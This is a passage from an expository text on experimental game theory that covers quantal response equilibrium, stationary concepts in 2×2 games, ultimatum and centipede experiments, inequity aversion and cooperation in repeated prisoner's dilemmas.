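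McKelvey and Palfrey proved that if the choice probabilities converge as the precision λ grows without limit, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. In a game with several equilibria, following these probabilities from random play as λ rises can select one of them. In the effort game from the first section, low effort is the better reply to a partner who chooses at random, so this path leads to the equilibrium in which both workers choose low effort. The value of λ depends on the units of payment, because multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten.

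The model also accounts for Capra's results. When the penalty is 5 cents, a claim that is too high costs little, so players often make such claims. Other players expect this and raise their own claims. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, credit Capra and her co-authors with showing that a single distribution of errors can explain how claims changed with the penalty.

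### How to estimate the precision

Nobody knows λ in advance, so researchers choose the value that makes the observed choices most likely. McKelvey and Palfrey did this for each block of Ochs's data. They first rescaled the payoffs so that both players had the same top prize, so their values of λ are on a different scale from those above. Bland and Turocy repeated the calculation and compared it with a popular shortcut. Each cell gives the percentages of Up and Left.

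| Rounds | Observed | Full method | λ | Shortcut | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7, 36.6 | 61.5, 38.3 | 1.86 | 55.7, 48.5 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3, 39.3 | 61.0, 40.5 | 1.57 | 60.1, 43.9 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0, 30.2 | 61.4, 30.1 | 3.31 | 61.7, 38.3 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5, 28.5 | 50, 20 | Infinite | 50, 50 | 0 |

The full method searches only among equilibria of the game, like those on the path above. The shortcut computes each option's expected payoff from the frequencies the experimenter observed, treats those payoffs as fixed, and finds the λ that best explains each player's choices, so it doesn't need to solve for an equilibrium. If people play a QRE, the two methods agree once there is enough data, but otherwise they can differ a great deal.

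In the last four rounds, the full method implies that play has reached Nash equilibrium, while the shortcut implies that people are choosing at random. Given how the others played, Up paid row players 1.14 and Down 0.715, and Left paid column players 0.545 and Right 0.455. The results differ because both groups chose the better option less than half the time, which no positive precision can produce. Bland and Turocy show that this can happen even when play is arbitrarily close to the Nash equilibrium, where the payoff differences are tiny and small fluctuations decide which option is better.

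They recommend the full method. The set of equilibria forms smooth curves, so a computer can start from random play at λ = 0 and follow the curve, checking the fit along the way. Several published studies, including one of Bland's own, relied on the shortcut. The full method also has a weakness here, because it estimates perfect precision from four rounds of play in which row players were on the wrong side of 50 per cent. That estimate is not strong evidence that Ochs's subjects had converged.

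### Can the model fit anything?

Haile and colleagues raised a more basic objection: the model rules out nothing if a researcher may freely choose the distribution of errors. In the model, each player adds a random error, averaging zero, to the expected payoff of every option and picks the option with the highest total. The logit formula follows if the errors are independent across options and come from one particular distribution. Haile and colleagues proved that for any pattern of behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, some distribution of errors reproduces it. This holds even if the errors must be independent, or must have the same distribution for every option.

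Their construction works as follows for two options. Suppose option A pays 1 less than option B, and a researcher wants to explain why people choose A 90 per cent of the time. Let the error on A be +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, and let B have no error. The average error on A is 1.35 − 1.35 = 0, as the model requires, but A looks better than B 90 per cent of the time.

Most applied work assumes the logit form, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but Haile and colleagues warn that a good fit may still mean little. In one three-by-three game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, almost any theory predicts that players will avoid one option. The logit model then allows nearly any split between the other two, as long as players choose the better one at least as often. Researchers also often estimate a new λ for each treatment, which gives the model more freedom to fit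 the data. According to Haile and colleagues, tests that held the error distribution fixed across games have sometimes rejected it.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey answered an early draft of this paper in 2005 with a narrower model called regular QRE. It drops the story about errors and puts four conditions directly on how players respond to payoffs:

- Every option has a positive probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
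- If the expected payoff of one option rises and the others stay the same, players choose it more often.
- Options with higher expected payoffs are chosen more often, which is the condition called monotonicity.

Monotonicity alone makes the model testable in a single game. In Ochs's game, it implies that row players must choose Up at least half the time. If they chose it less often, Left would pay more than Right, so column players would choose Left more than half the time. But Up pays more than Down whenever the probability of Left is above 20 per cent, so row players would then choose Up more than half the time, a contradiction. Similar reasoning shows that column players must choose Left between 20 and 50 per cent of the time. Every regular QRE is therefore in a region that covers 15 per cent of all possible combinations of the two probabilities. The first three blocks of Ochs's data fall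 inside this region, and the last four rounds fall outside.

With this reply, monotonicity becomes an assumption about people that could be false. It fails if errors are larger for some options than for others, as they might be for an option with unusually large or complicated payoffs. M equilibrium, a set-valued theory explained in a later section, also assumes monotonicity but allows beliefs to be wrong.

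### Five predictions for twelve games

*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) compared Nash equilibrium, QRE and three other theories of where play settles, using twelve games whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed. The experiment had 864 students in Bonn, divided into 108 independent groups of eight, with four players in each role. Each group played one game for 200 rounds with random rematching, and players saw the opponent's choice and payoff after each round. The study tested how well each theory predicted how often the players in a group chose each option.

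Besides Nash equilibrium and logit QRE, the candidates were:

- **Action-sampling equilibrium.** Each player looks at seven past choices by opponents and picks the best response to that sample.
- **Payoff-sampling equilibrium.** Each player tries each option six times and picks the one with the higher total payoff.
- **Impulse balance equilibrium.** After each round, a player who could have earned more with the other option feels a pull towards it, in proportion to the amount missed. Payoffs below the amount the player could have guaranteed count as losses and have double weight. In equilibrium the pulls in the two directions are equal.

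One of the games shows how they work. The payoffs always add up to 18.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Up gains the row player 1 if the opponent chooses Left and costs 10 if the opponent chooses Right. It is therefore the better option only if Left has a probability above 10/11. A row player who samples seven past choices will choose Up only if all seven were Left, which happens with probability *l*⁷. By the same reasoning, a column player chooses Left only if all seven sampled choices were Down, with probability (1 − *u*)⁷. The two equations hold together at *u* = 0.057 and *l* = 0.664. The other predictions follow from similar calculations, with the λ that Bland and Turocy estimate for this game in the case of QRE:

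| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 9% | 91% |
| Logit QRE | 4% | 67% |
| Action-sampling | 6% | 66% |
| Payoff-sampling | 7% | 64% |
| Impulse balance | 7% | 58% |
| **Observed** | **8%** | **69%** |

Nash equilibrium is almost right about the row players but misses the column players by more than 20 points. The other four are much closer overall, and so close to each other that it is hard to say which is best.

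Selten and Chmura measured the squared distance between each prediction and the observed frequencies. They ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff-sampling, action-sampling, QRE and Nash equilibrium. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2009), in *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'*, found errors in their calculations. In the corrected results, Nash equilibrium was clearly the worst and the other four fitted about equally well.

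Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections but thought "about equally well" went too far. Their new tests give this ranking over all twelve games:

1. Action-sampling, payoff-sampling and impulse balance, with no significant difference among them.
2. Logit QRE, significantly behind the two sampling theories but not significantly behind impulse balance.
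3. Nash equilibrium, significantly behind all the others.

Within the first group, impulse balance did better than the sampling theories in games where the players' payoffs did not add up to a constant, and worse in games where they did.

The two sides also disagreed about why impulse balance does well. Brunner and colleagues suspected that the reason was its double weight on losses. When they added this weight to the other three non-Nash theories and tested them on data from earlier experiments, all three beat impulse balance. Selten and colleagues replied that in their own twelve games the same addition made Nash equilibrium and both sampling theories worse, with no significant difference to QRE overall. Selten and colleagues' evidence is broader, since the earlier data covered few games.

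They also pointed out that the best-fitting parameters varied widely between data sets. The best λ ranged from 0 to 3.62, and the best sample size ranged from 1 to 12 for action-sampling and from 1 to 6 for payoff-sampling. When λ is 0, the theory predicts only random choice. Impulse balance has no parameter to fit, so it can predict play in a new game before anyone has collected data.

### How people might learn

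All five theories describe where play might settle but not how it gets there. Models of learning describe that process, and most belong to one of two families.

In reinforcement learning, each option has a score. When a player chooses an option, the payoff is added to its score, and the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total score. The player does not need to know anything about the opponent or even the payoff table. In belief-based learning, players track what opponents have done and respond to it. In the oldest version, fictitious play, each player best responds to the opponent's average behaviour so far.

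Neither kind of learning has to end at a Nash equilibrium. If fictitious play settles on one choice for each player, those choices form an equilibrium, because each is a best response to the other. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in games of pure conflict the players' average frequencies approach equilibrium. But in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three choices per player in which the players go round in ever longer cycles and even the averages never settle. Where the averages do converge on a mixed equilibrium, the choices themselves can still come in long, predictable runs. Brown and Rosenthal found a milder version of this in O'Neill's data, where the averages were near equilibrium but the choices depended on past play.

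Errors change where learning settles. If players respond to their beliefs with the logit formula instead of always choosing the best option, a state in which beliefs and behaviour stop changing is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). In the traveller's dilemma with a small penalty, such players can settle on high claims. Selten and Chmura note that reinforcement requires only a player's own payoffs, while sampling opponents' actions or responding to the impulses in their theory requires seeing what the opponent chose and knowing the payoff table.

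Their data cannot show which rule people use. Nash equilibrium fitted the second hundred rounds better than the first, but so did the sampling theories, and the authors drew no conclusion about where play was heading. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) later simulated several learning rules on the same twelve games. Two of them, one based on impulses and one on sampling opponents' actions, reproduced the average frequencies well. A different rule best predicted each person's next choice. It combines learning from the payoffs players received with learning from the payoffs they would have received with another choice.

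## Games played in turns

In the games so far, each player chose without seeing the other's move. When players move one after the other, theorists usually rely on subgame perfection, the refinement that ruled out the incumbent's empty threat in the chain-store table. Experimenters have tested it mainly with two simple games, the ultimatum game and the centipede game, and most people depart from its predictions in both.

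### Reasoning back from the last move

A subgame starts at one player's decision, when everyone knows the moves that led there, and includes everything that can follow. A profile of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. If the game has a last move, backward induction finds such a profile. It starts with the best choice at the last decision, takes that choice as given to find the best choice at the decision before it, and works back to the first decision.

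In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder accepts, the two players split the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is ten coins and each player wants as many as possible. The responder moves last and prefers any coin to none, so they will accept every offer of one coin or more. So the proposer offers one coin, or none if the responder would accept that too.

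Other divisions can occur in Nash equilibria that are not subgame perfect. If the responder plans to reject anything below four coins, the proposer's best offer is four, and the responder loses nothing by having this plan because no lower offer arrives. The equilibrium is not subgame perfect because, if the proposer did offer three, the responder would lose three coins by rejecting. Nash equilibrium therefore allows generous offers, but it rules out actual rejections of positive offers if responders care only about their own money, because accepting would have paid more.

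### Ultimatum offers and rejections

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the game first, with 21 pairs and sums of 4 to 10 Deutschmarks. Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, reports that the average offer was 37 per cent of the sum, seven proposers offered half, and every offer was above one mark. When the subjects played again a week later, the average fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half. Responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

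Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The average offer was 40 per cent of the sum, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Experience lowered offers. Larger stakes also lowered them, but the predicted difference between the smallest stakes and the largest, which were worth more than a sixth of a year's average income, was less than six percentage points.

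Rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher in studies that asked responders to state in advance the lowest offer they would accept. Rejection rates also varied more between regions of the world than offers did, though Oosterbeek and colleagues mostly failed to link the differences to measures of national culture.

Selfish proposers who expect low offers to be rejected should make substantial ones, so an offer of 40 per cent need not be generous. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, reports that most responders reject offers of 20 per cent or less. A proposer who offers 20 per cent therefore keeps the other 80 per cent less than half the time and earns under 40 per cent on average, while a safe equal split earns 50. This reasoning does not explain why responders reject low offers, since they know exactly how much money they give up by doing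 so.

### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns to either take the larger of two pots, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles both pots and gives the other player the next turn. These are the payoffs in dollars if the game ends at each point in the four-move version:

| | Red takes, move 1 | Blue takes, move 2 | Red takes, move 3 | Blue takes, move 4 | Nobody takes |
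|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 6.40 |
| **Blue** | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3.20 | 1.60 |

At move 4, Blue gets 3.20 by taking and 1.60 by passing, so Blue takes. Red foresees this at move 3 and takes 1.60 rather than pass and get 0.80. Blue foresees that at move 2 and takes 0.80 rather than pass and get 0.40. Red therefore takes 0.40 at move 1 rather than pass and get 0.20. The game should end at once, although both players would earn more if it ran to move 3 or beyond.

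McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran this version, a six-move version, and a four-move version with payoffs four times as large. Each of their 138 students played about ten games, never meeting the same opponent twice. The table gives the percentage of players who took the money among those who reached each move:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
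| **Four moves** | 7 | 38 | 65 | 75 | | |
| **Four moves, high payoffs** | 15 | 44 | 67 | 69 | | |
| **Six moves** | 1 | 6 | 21 | 53 | 73 | 85 |

Only one of the 138 players took the money at every opportunity, and nine always passed, according to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*. Later games tended to end sooner.

Most of this passing was profitable. Compared with taking now, a player who passes gets half as much if the opponent then takes, and four times as much if the opponent passes and the player takes at their next turn. Passing therefore pays on average if the opponent's chance of passing is above one in seven. In the four-move game, the opponent passed 62 per cent of the time after Red passed at move 1, 35 per cent after Blue passed at move 2 and 25 per cent after Red passed at move 3. Only at move 4 was passing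 certain to lose money.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained the pattern by players' doubt about each other's motives. Suppose 5 per cent of players are altruists who always pass, and everyone knows this but cannot tell who they are. A selfish Blue can then gain by passing at move 2, because Red may mistake Blue for an altruist and pass again. But if every selfish Blue passed, Red would learn nothing from it. In equilibrium, selfish Blues pass just often enough that Red, on seeing a pass, thinks there is a one-in-seven chance of facing an altruist. In the four-move game, the model predicts that everyone passes at move 1, as long as more than one player in 49 is an altruist. With 5 per cent altruists, it predicts that 65, 86 and 86 per cent of the players who reach moves 2, 3 and 4 take. Real players took less often at those moves, but the model reproduces the rise in taking as the game goes on.

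In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) tested this explanation with a game in which passing doesn't change the total money. The two pots start equal, and each pass moves a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger. Taking at move 1 gives both players the same amount, so selfish and fair-minded players alike should take immediately. More than half the games still went past the first move, though players then took quickly. Fey and colleagues found that quantal response equilibrium fitted the data best. It also fits the original game, where a mistaken pass costs little early on and more later.

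### Chess players

Another possibility is that people cannot reason backwards. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested this with chess players, who are used to reasoning that way. When chess players faced each other at a tournament, 69 per cent took the money at the first move, including all 26 grandmasters. In the laboratory, chess players did so less often when their opponents were students, which makes sense if they doubted that students would reason the same way.

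In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the tournament experiment as closely as they could, with 206 chess players, and got the opposite result. The payoffs began at $4 and $1 and could reach $256 and $64. Only 3.9 per cent of first movers stopped at once, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did. About 45 per cent of games reached the fifth move, and 37 per cent of players who reached the sixth and last move passed, which was certain to lose them $64. First movers who passed at the start earned $44.85 on average.

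The same people played the Race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. If they may add numbers from 1 to 9, the second player can always bring the total to 10, then 20, and so on up to 100. If they may add numbers from 1 to 10, the first player can win by starting with 1 and then reaching 12, 23, 34 and so on up to 89. Someone who knows these totals and can reach them wins whatever the opponent does, so neither generosity nor doubt about the opponent matters.

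In the first version, 57 per cent of pairs had a player who found the winning path at its first number, compared with 13 per cent in the second. Of the fifteen people who played both versions without a mistake, ten moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed.

Levitt and colleagues conclude that the centipede game is a poor test of backward induction, and the 15 perfect players are good evidence for this. They do not establish why their results differ so much from those of Palacios-Huerta and Volij. Unlike the earlier subjects, theirs played the centipede and race games with the same partner, but this seems unlikely to explain the difference, because those who played the centipede game first stopped at the first move even less often. One grandmaster said of the unseen opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue." One possible reason for such cooperation is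 that tournament players sometimes agree on draws or on splitting prizes.

### Money, fairness and mistakes

Theorists disagree about whether such results refute equilibrium or only the assumption that players care about nothing but their own money. Samuelson's *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics* (2004) traces this dispute over the ultimatum game. Some defended the standard theory by arguing that the game is unusually lopsided. Two-stage bargaining games did give results closer to subgame perfection, but later experiments were mixed. Others kept the equilibrium reasoning and changed the payoffs to include more than money. "Fairness" is too vague to define these payoffs, because a researcher can adjust its meaning after every result.

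In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a precise version. A player *i* who receives *x*ᵢ when the other receives *x*ⱼ has the utility

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0).

Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind and β how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than α.

Suppose a responder is offered a share *s* of the sum, less than half. Accepting gives utility *s* − α(1 − 2*s*), and rejecting gives zero because both players then get nothing. The responder therefore rejects if

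*s* < α / (1 + 2α).

With α = 1/2 the responder rejects offers below 25 per cent, with α = 1 below 33 per cent and with α = 2 below 40 per cent. Nobody rejects an equal split, however large α is. A proposer with β above 1/2 offers half because they dislike being ahead, while one with a lower β offers the least they expect the responder to accept. In the chain-store table, the entrant gets 3 and the incumbent 1 if the incumbent does not fight entry, so the incumbent's threat to fight is credible if its α is above 1/2.

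The formula alone does not predict rejections in equilibrium, because a proposer who knew the responder's α would offer just enough for the responder to accept. Responders reject 16 per cent of offers, so proposers must sometimes misjudge responders or not know what they want. Explaining the rejections therefore requires both social preferences and doubt about the other player's motives.

Noisy choice explains less of the ultimatum game. If responders cared only about money and rejected offers by mistake, how often they rejected would depend on the amount they gave up. Making the sum to be divided 48 per cent larger would then have the same effect on rejections as raising a 30 per cent offer to 44 per cent. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that it had the same effect as adding one percentage point to the offer, so responders care a great deal about their share. Learning models offer another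 explanation in which players are selfish, since a little noise can keep them far from subgame perfection for a long time. Samuelson doubts this explanation because it is hard to say what a responder in such a simple game has left to learn.

In the centipede game, a player who passes just before the opponent takes ends up with less money and also falls behind. Anyone with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences dislikes this even more than a selfish player would, so backward induction with their formula still predicts that the first player takes immediately, for any α and β they allow. A Blue player who passes at move 4 gives up $1.60 while Red gains $5.60, and must have some other motive or be making a mistake.

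Ultimatum rejections are strong evidence against purely selfish preferences, while play in the constant-sum centipede is strong evidence that players make errors and expect others to make them. Neither result shows that players fail to respond to their beliefs. Samuelson reports that most people's choices in dictator games, where one person simply divides money, are consistent with stable preferences, even when those preferences are not selfish. Researchers can measure players' preferences over the outcomes directly, as Paul Healy has done, or allow for social preferences within a theory that also permits wrong beliefs, as some tests of M equilibrium do.

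### How people read an unexpected move

Backward induction also requires players to keep expecting others to follow it after someone has departed from it. If Red should have taken at move 1 but passed, Blue has to decide what kind of player would do that. Textbooks usually treat the pass as a rare mistake that is unlikely to recur, so Blue should still expect sensible play. Trembling-hand perfection likewise treats mistakes as independent.

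This is hard to test in the centipede game, where a pass could be a mistake, a kindness or a trick. In *Off-Path Beliefs*, Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026) therefore removed the opponent and asked 225 people in Britain to choose between amounts of money for themselves, shown as balls in a box. In nine single problems, people picked one of two balls. The lower was worth £0.45, £0.95 or £1.35, and the higher was worth £0.10, £0.60 or £1.20 more. In 27 two-stage problems, they first picked one of two boxes and then a ball from it. Picking the box without the most valuable ball is an off-path move, one that a player who makes no mistakes would never make, and concern for others cannot explain it.

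Another 225 people predicted these choices, and accurate predictions gave them a better chance of winning a £3 bonus. For each two-stage problem, they estimated how likely the chooser was to pick each box, and how likely someone who had picked that box was to take the lower ball.

| | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ball, single problem | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| Off-path box | 5.7% | 17.0% |
| Lower ball after the on-path box | 1.8% | 12.8% |
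| Lower ball after the off-path box | 12.7% | 18.5% |

Mistakes were rare, but people who had just made one were about seven times as likely to make another as people who had not. This is because some people err more often than others. If nine people in ten never err and the tenth errs a quarter of the time, the average error rate is 2.5 per cent, but every off-path move comes from the error-prone group, so the chance of a second error is 25 per cent. In line with this, Gonçalves and colleagues found that choosers who made more mistakes in the single problems also made more off-path moves and more mistakes after them.

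For each extra pound that a chooser gave up by picking the wrong box (the off-path move), the chance of a second mistake rose by about 23 percentage points. Predictors expected a rise of only about 4 points.

Predictors recognized that a further mistake was more likely after an off-path move, but they greatly underestimated the increase. They raised their estimate by 4 percentage points above the single-problem rate, when the true increase was 10. By the researchers' measure, they used about a ninth of the information in the move. Their estimate after an off-path move was still too high, because they overestimated the rate of mistakes everywhere.

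Thirteen per cent of predictors, whom Gonçalves and colleagues call perfection believers, gave every off-path move a probability of zero. When asked to suppose that someone had made such a move, they expected no more mistakes than usual, which is how the textbooks assume people reason. Predictors who gave off-path moves a probability of between 5 and 10 per cent raised their estimates of mistakes considerably more.

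Choosers may also have been guarding against their own mistakes, since they picked the off-path box more often when its lower-valued ball was worth more than the other box's. This precaution would make sense only if they expected to pick the wrong ball more than one time in six, but the error rate did not exceed 4.4 per cent in any problem.

The choosers had no opponent, so the experiment cannot show how players interpret a move that might be kind or cunning. But it is evidence against treating an unexpected move as an isolated accident. If passing in a centipede game also signals that a player is likely to pass again, an opponent who notices this has a reason to pass too, because a one-in-seven chance of another pass is enough to make passing profitable.

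## Games repeated with the same partner

In the centipede game, a player gains by passing if the opponent is likely enough to pass in return. Similarly, when two people play a prisoner's dilemma with each other many times, each may give up money now to keep the other cooperating later. The equilibrium prediction depends on whether the players know which round will be the last.

### How repetition changes the prediction

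Some sessions in Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) used the following payoffs, in points worth 0.6 cents each, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 40, 40 | 12, 50 |
| **Defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

Defecting earns a player 50 instead of 40 if the other cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the other defects, so two people who play once should both defect and get 25 each.

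Suppose instead that they play ten rounds and both know this. Backward induction from the tenth round predicts defection in every round. Unlike in the ultimatum game, Nash equilibrium alone makes the same prediction. In the last round in which anyone would cooperate, a cooperating player could gain by defecting instead and would lose nothing later, because the opponent will defect in all the remaining rounds anyway.

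In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced a way to remove the known last round. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability δ (delta), which the players know. On average it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is 2 rounds if δ is 1/2 and 4 if δ is 3/4. Backward induction can't start, because any round may have another after it.

Cooperation can then be an equilibrium. Suppose the other player follows a strategy called Grim, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects in every later round. A player who keeps cooperating expects 40/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 50 at once and 25 in each later round, which is 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ) in expectation. Cooperating is at least as good if

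40/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 40 ≥ 50 − 25δ, so δ must be at least 0.4. The calculation is the same in every round because the expected number of remaining rounds never changes. The threat in Grim is credible, since defecting is the best response to someone who will always defect. Two players who follow Grim are therefore in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is 0.4 or higher. Below 0.4, no strategy can sustain cooperation in every round. A player can always guarantee 25 per round by defecting, so no punishment is harsher than Grim's.

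Always defecting remains an equilibrium at any δ, and there are many others. According to the folk theorem, if δ is high enough, any pair of average payoffs can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that some pattern of choices produces it and it gives each player at least what they can guarantee on their own, which is 25 here. In one such equilibrium, the row player defects in two rounds out of five while the column player always cooperates, so they average 44 and about 29, and the column player accepts this because the alternative is 25.

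Dal Bó and Fréchette note that, for the game in the table above, δ = 1/2 is already high enough for the theorem to apply in full. The equilibrium payoffs then cover 54 per cent of the area of all possible payoff pairs, and the frequency of cooperation in equilibrium can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Where cooperation grows and where it fades

Repetition raises cooperation much more once subjects have experience, though early experiments suggested that it matters little. Roth and Murnighan found that first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 per cent when they raised the probability of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9. Their subjects played one repeated game in each condition, against a programmed opponent, and so had little chance to learn. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 later papers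 with 2,415 subjects to estimate the effect of experience with the same payoffs. They estimated that the higher probability adds about 14 percentage points to cooperation in the first repeated game and raises it from 20 to 81 per cent by the fifteenth.

In their own experiment, 266 students at New York University played between 23 and 77 repeated games each. They kept the same partner throughout each game, and a computer then randomly rematched them. The payoff from mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the continuation probability was 1/2 or 3/4, giving six treatments. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the continuation probability is at least 0.72 for a payoff of 32, 0.4 for 40 and 0.08 for 48. Equilibrium therefore rules out cooperation only in the treatment with a payoff of 32 and a probability of 1/2.

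In the treatment where equilibrium rules out cooperation, first-round cooperation fell from 29 per cent in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to under 6 per cent in those that began after round 110, so the theory's one firm prediction was right. In the other five treatments, equilibrium allows any amount of cooperation, so no result could have counted against it. Average first-round cooperation in those treatments ranged from 19 to 85 per cent. A theory can fail by allowing so much that it tells us almost nothing about what people will do, which is why Selten's score for theories that predict a set, explained in a later section, subtracts the size of the set.

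Dal Bó and Fréchette looked for something that separates the five treatments, and found it in the risk of cooperating with someone who defects. Suppose a player thinks the other will either follow Grim, with probability *p*, or always defect. With the table above and δ = 3/4, the expected totals are:

| | Other player follows Grim | Other player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow Grim** | 160 | 87 |
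| **Always defect** | 125 | 100 |

Against a defector, Grim earns 12 in the first round and 25 in each of the three further rounds expected, 87 in total. Compared with always defecting, it gains 35 if the other player follows Grim and loses 13 if the other player defects. If *p* is the probability that the other player follows Grim, the two strategies are equally good when 35*p* = 13(1 − *p*), so *p* = 13/48, or 27 per cent. A player who is more than 27 per cent sure of meeting a cooperator therefore does better by playing Grim. Dal Bó and Fréchette call the range of beliefs below this point the basin of attraction of always defect, so its size here is 27 per cent.

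With the same table and δ = 1/2, Grim gains only 5 against another Grim player and still loses 13 against a defector. The basin grows to 13/18, or 72 per cent, although δ is still above the threshold of 0.4. These are the results for all six treatments, in order of the size of the basin:

| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Continuation probability | Basin of always defect | First-round cooperation, first game | First-round cooperation, all games |
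|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | 100% | 34% | 10% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Play in the first game is a poor predictor of how a treatment will turn out. With a payoff of 40, cooperation started higher under the lower continuation probability than under the higher one, but ended far lower. Averaged over all games, cooperation exceeded its starting level only in the two treatments with the smallest basins.

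When the basin is smaller than one half, cooperation is risk dominant, meaning that Grim is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow Grim or always defect. This condition does not guarantee high cooperation either. In the treatment with a 38 per cent basin, cooperation stayed around 40 per cent. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated much longer sessions of that treatment, and cooperation still stayed near 40 per cent.

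The pooled data show the same pattern. In the seventh repeated game, first-round cooperation was 14 per cent where cooperation could not occur in equilibrium and 49 per cent where it could. It was 16 per cent where cooperation was not risk dominant and 56 per cent where it was. The threshold predicts worse than the basin because it does not depend on what a cooperator loses against a defector. Changing the 12 in the table to 0 would leave the threshold at 0.4 but raise the basin at δ = 3/4 from 27 to 42 per cent. Matthias Blonski and two co-authors ran a treatment in which a cooperator's loss against a defector was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation, and few people cooperated although δ was well above the threshold.

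Cooperation also depends on a person's own history. In the pooled data, subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had started that way, although they were probably now playing someone else. They were also about 6 points more likely to start by cooperating after a 15-round game than after a 5-round one. A few chance encounters can therefore push a group towards cooperation or defection if its beliefs start near the edge of the basin. The basin predicts averages across treatments better than it predicts any single session. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko still describe the determinants of cooperation in these games as unclear.

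### Games with a known last round

When players know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last, equilibrium predicts that they never cooperate, but in experiments they cooperate a great deal. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, did find more cooperation in games with a random ending than in games of fixed length with the same expected number of rounds, as the theory implies.

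Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 students at Bielefeld play 25 ten-round games against changing opponents. Each player earned 60 pfennigs per round from mutual cooperation and 10 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gained 145 and the other player lost 50. The experimenters asked for each decision by intercom, and the students also wrote down their reasons and what they expected their opponent to do. Students believed they would never meet the same opponent twice, but each played only the other five members of a small group, a deception that experimental economists now avoid.

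Players first learned to cooperate and then learned to stop before the end. Selten and Stoecker counted a game as cooperative if both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds and, once either had defected, both defected from the next round to the end. In the fifth game, 3 of the 18 pairs played this way, and in the 24th all 18 did. The average round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. The speed of this shift varied widely between groups, and in the last game the average was 5.5 in one group of six and 9.0 in another.

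Someone who expects the opponent to defect from round 9 does best by defecting from round 8, which earns 145 in that round instead of 60. If everyone reasons this way, cooperation unravels from the end. Selten and Stoecker modelled this with three probabilities for each player. A player whose opponent defected first, or in the same round, may plan to defect one round earlier next time. A player who defected first may plan to wait one round longer, because the opponent might have gone on cooperating. Of 585 observed reactions, 21 went in a direction the model rules out. Probabilities estimated from the first 20 games successfully predicted the last five. The experiment was too short to show whether the round in which players planned to defect would have stopped moving before cooperation disappeared.

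Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, had offered an explanation in which the players are rational. If each player is slightly unsure of the other's options, motives or behaviour, cooperating until near the end can be an equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey used the same idea for the centipede game. Selten and Stoecker objected that the theory predicts this pattern of cooperation from the first game, whereas their subjects took many games to reach it.

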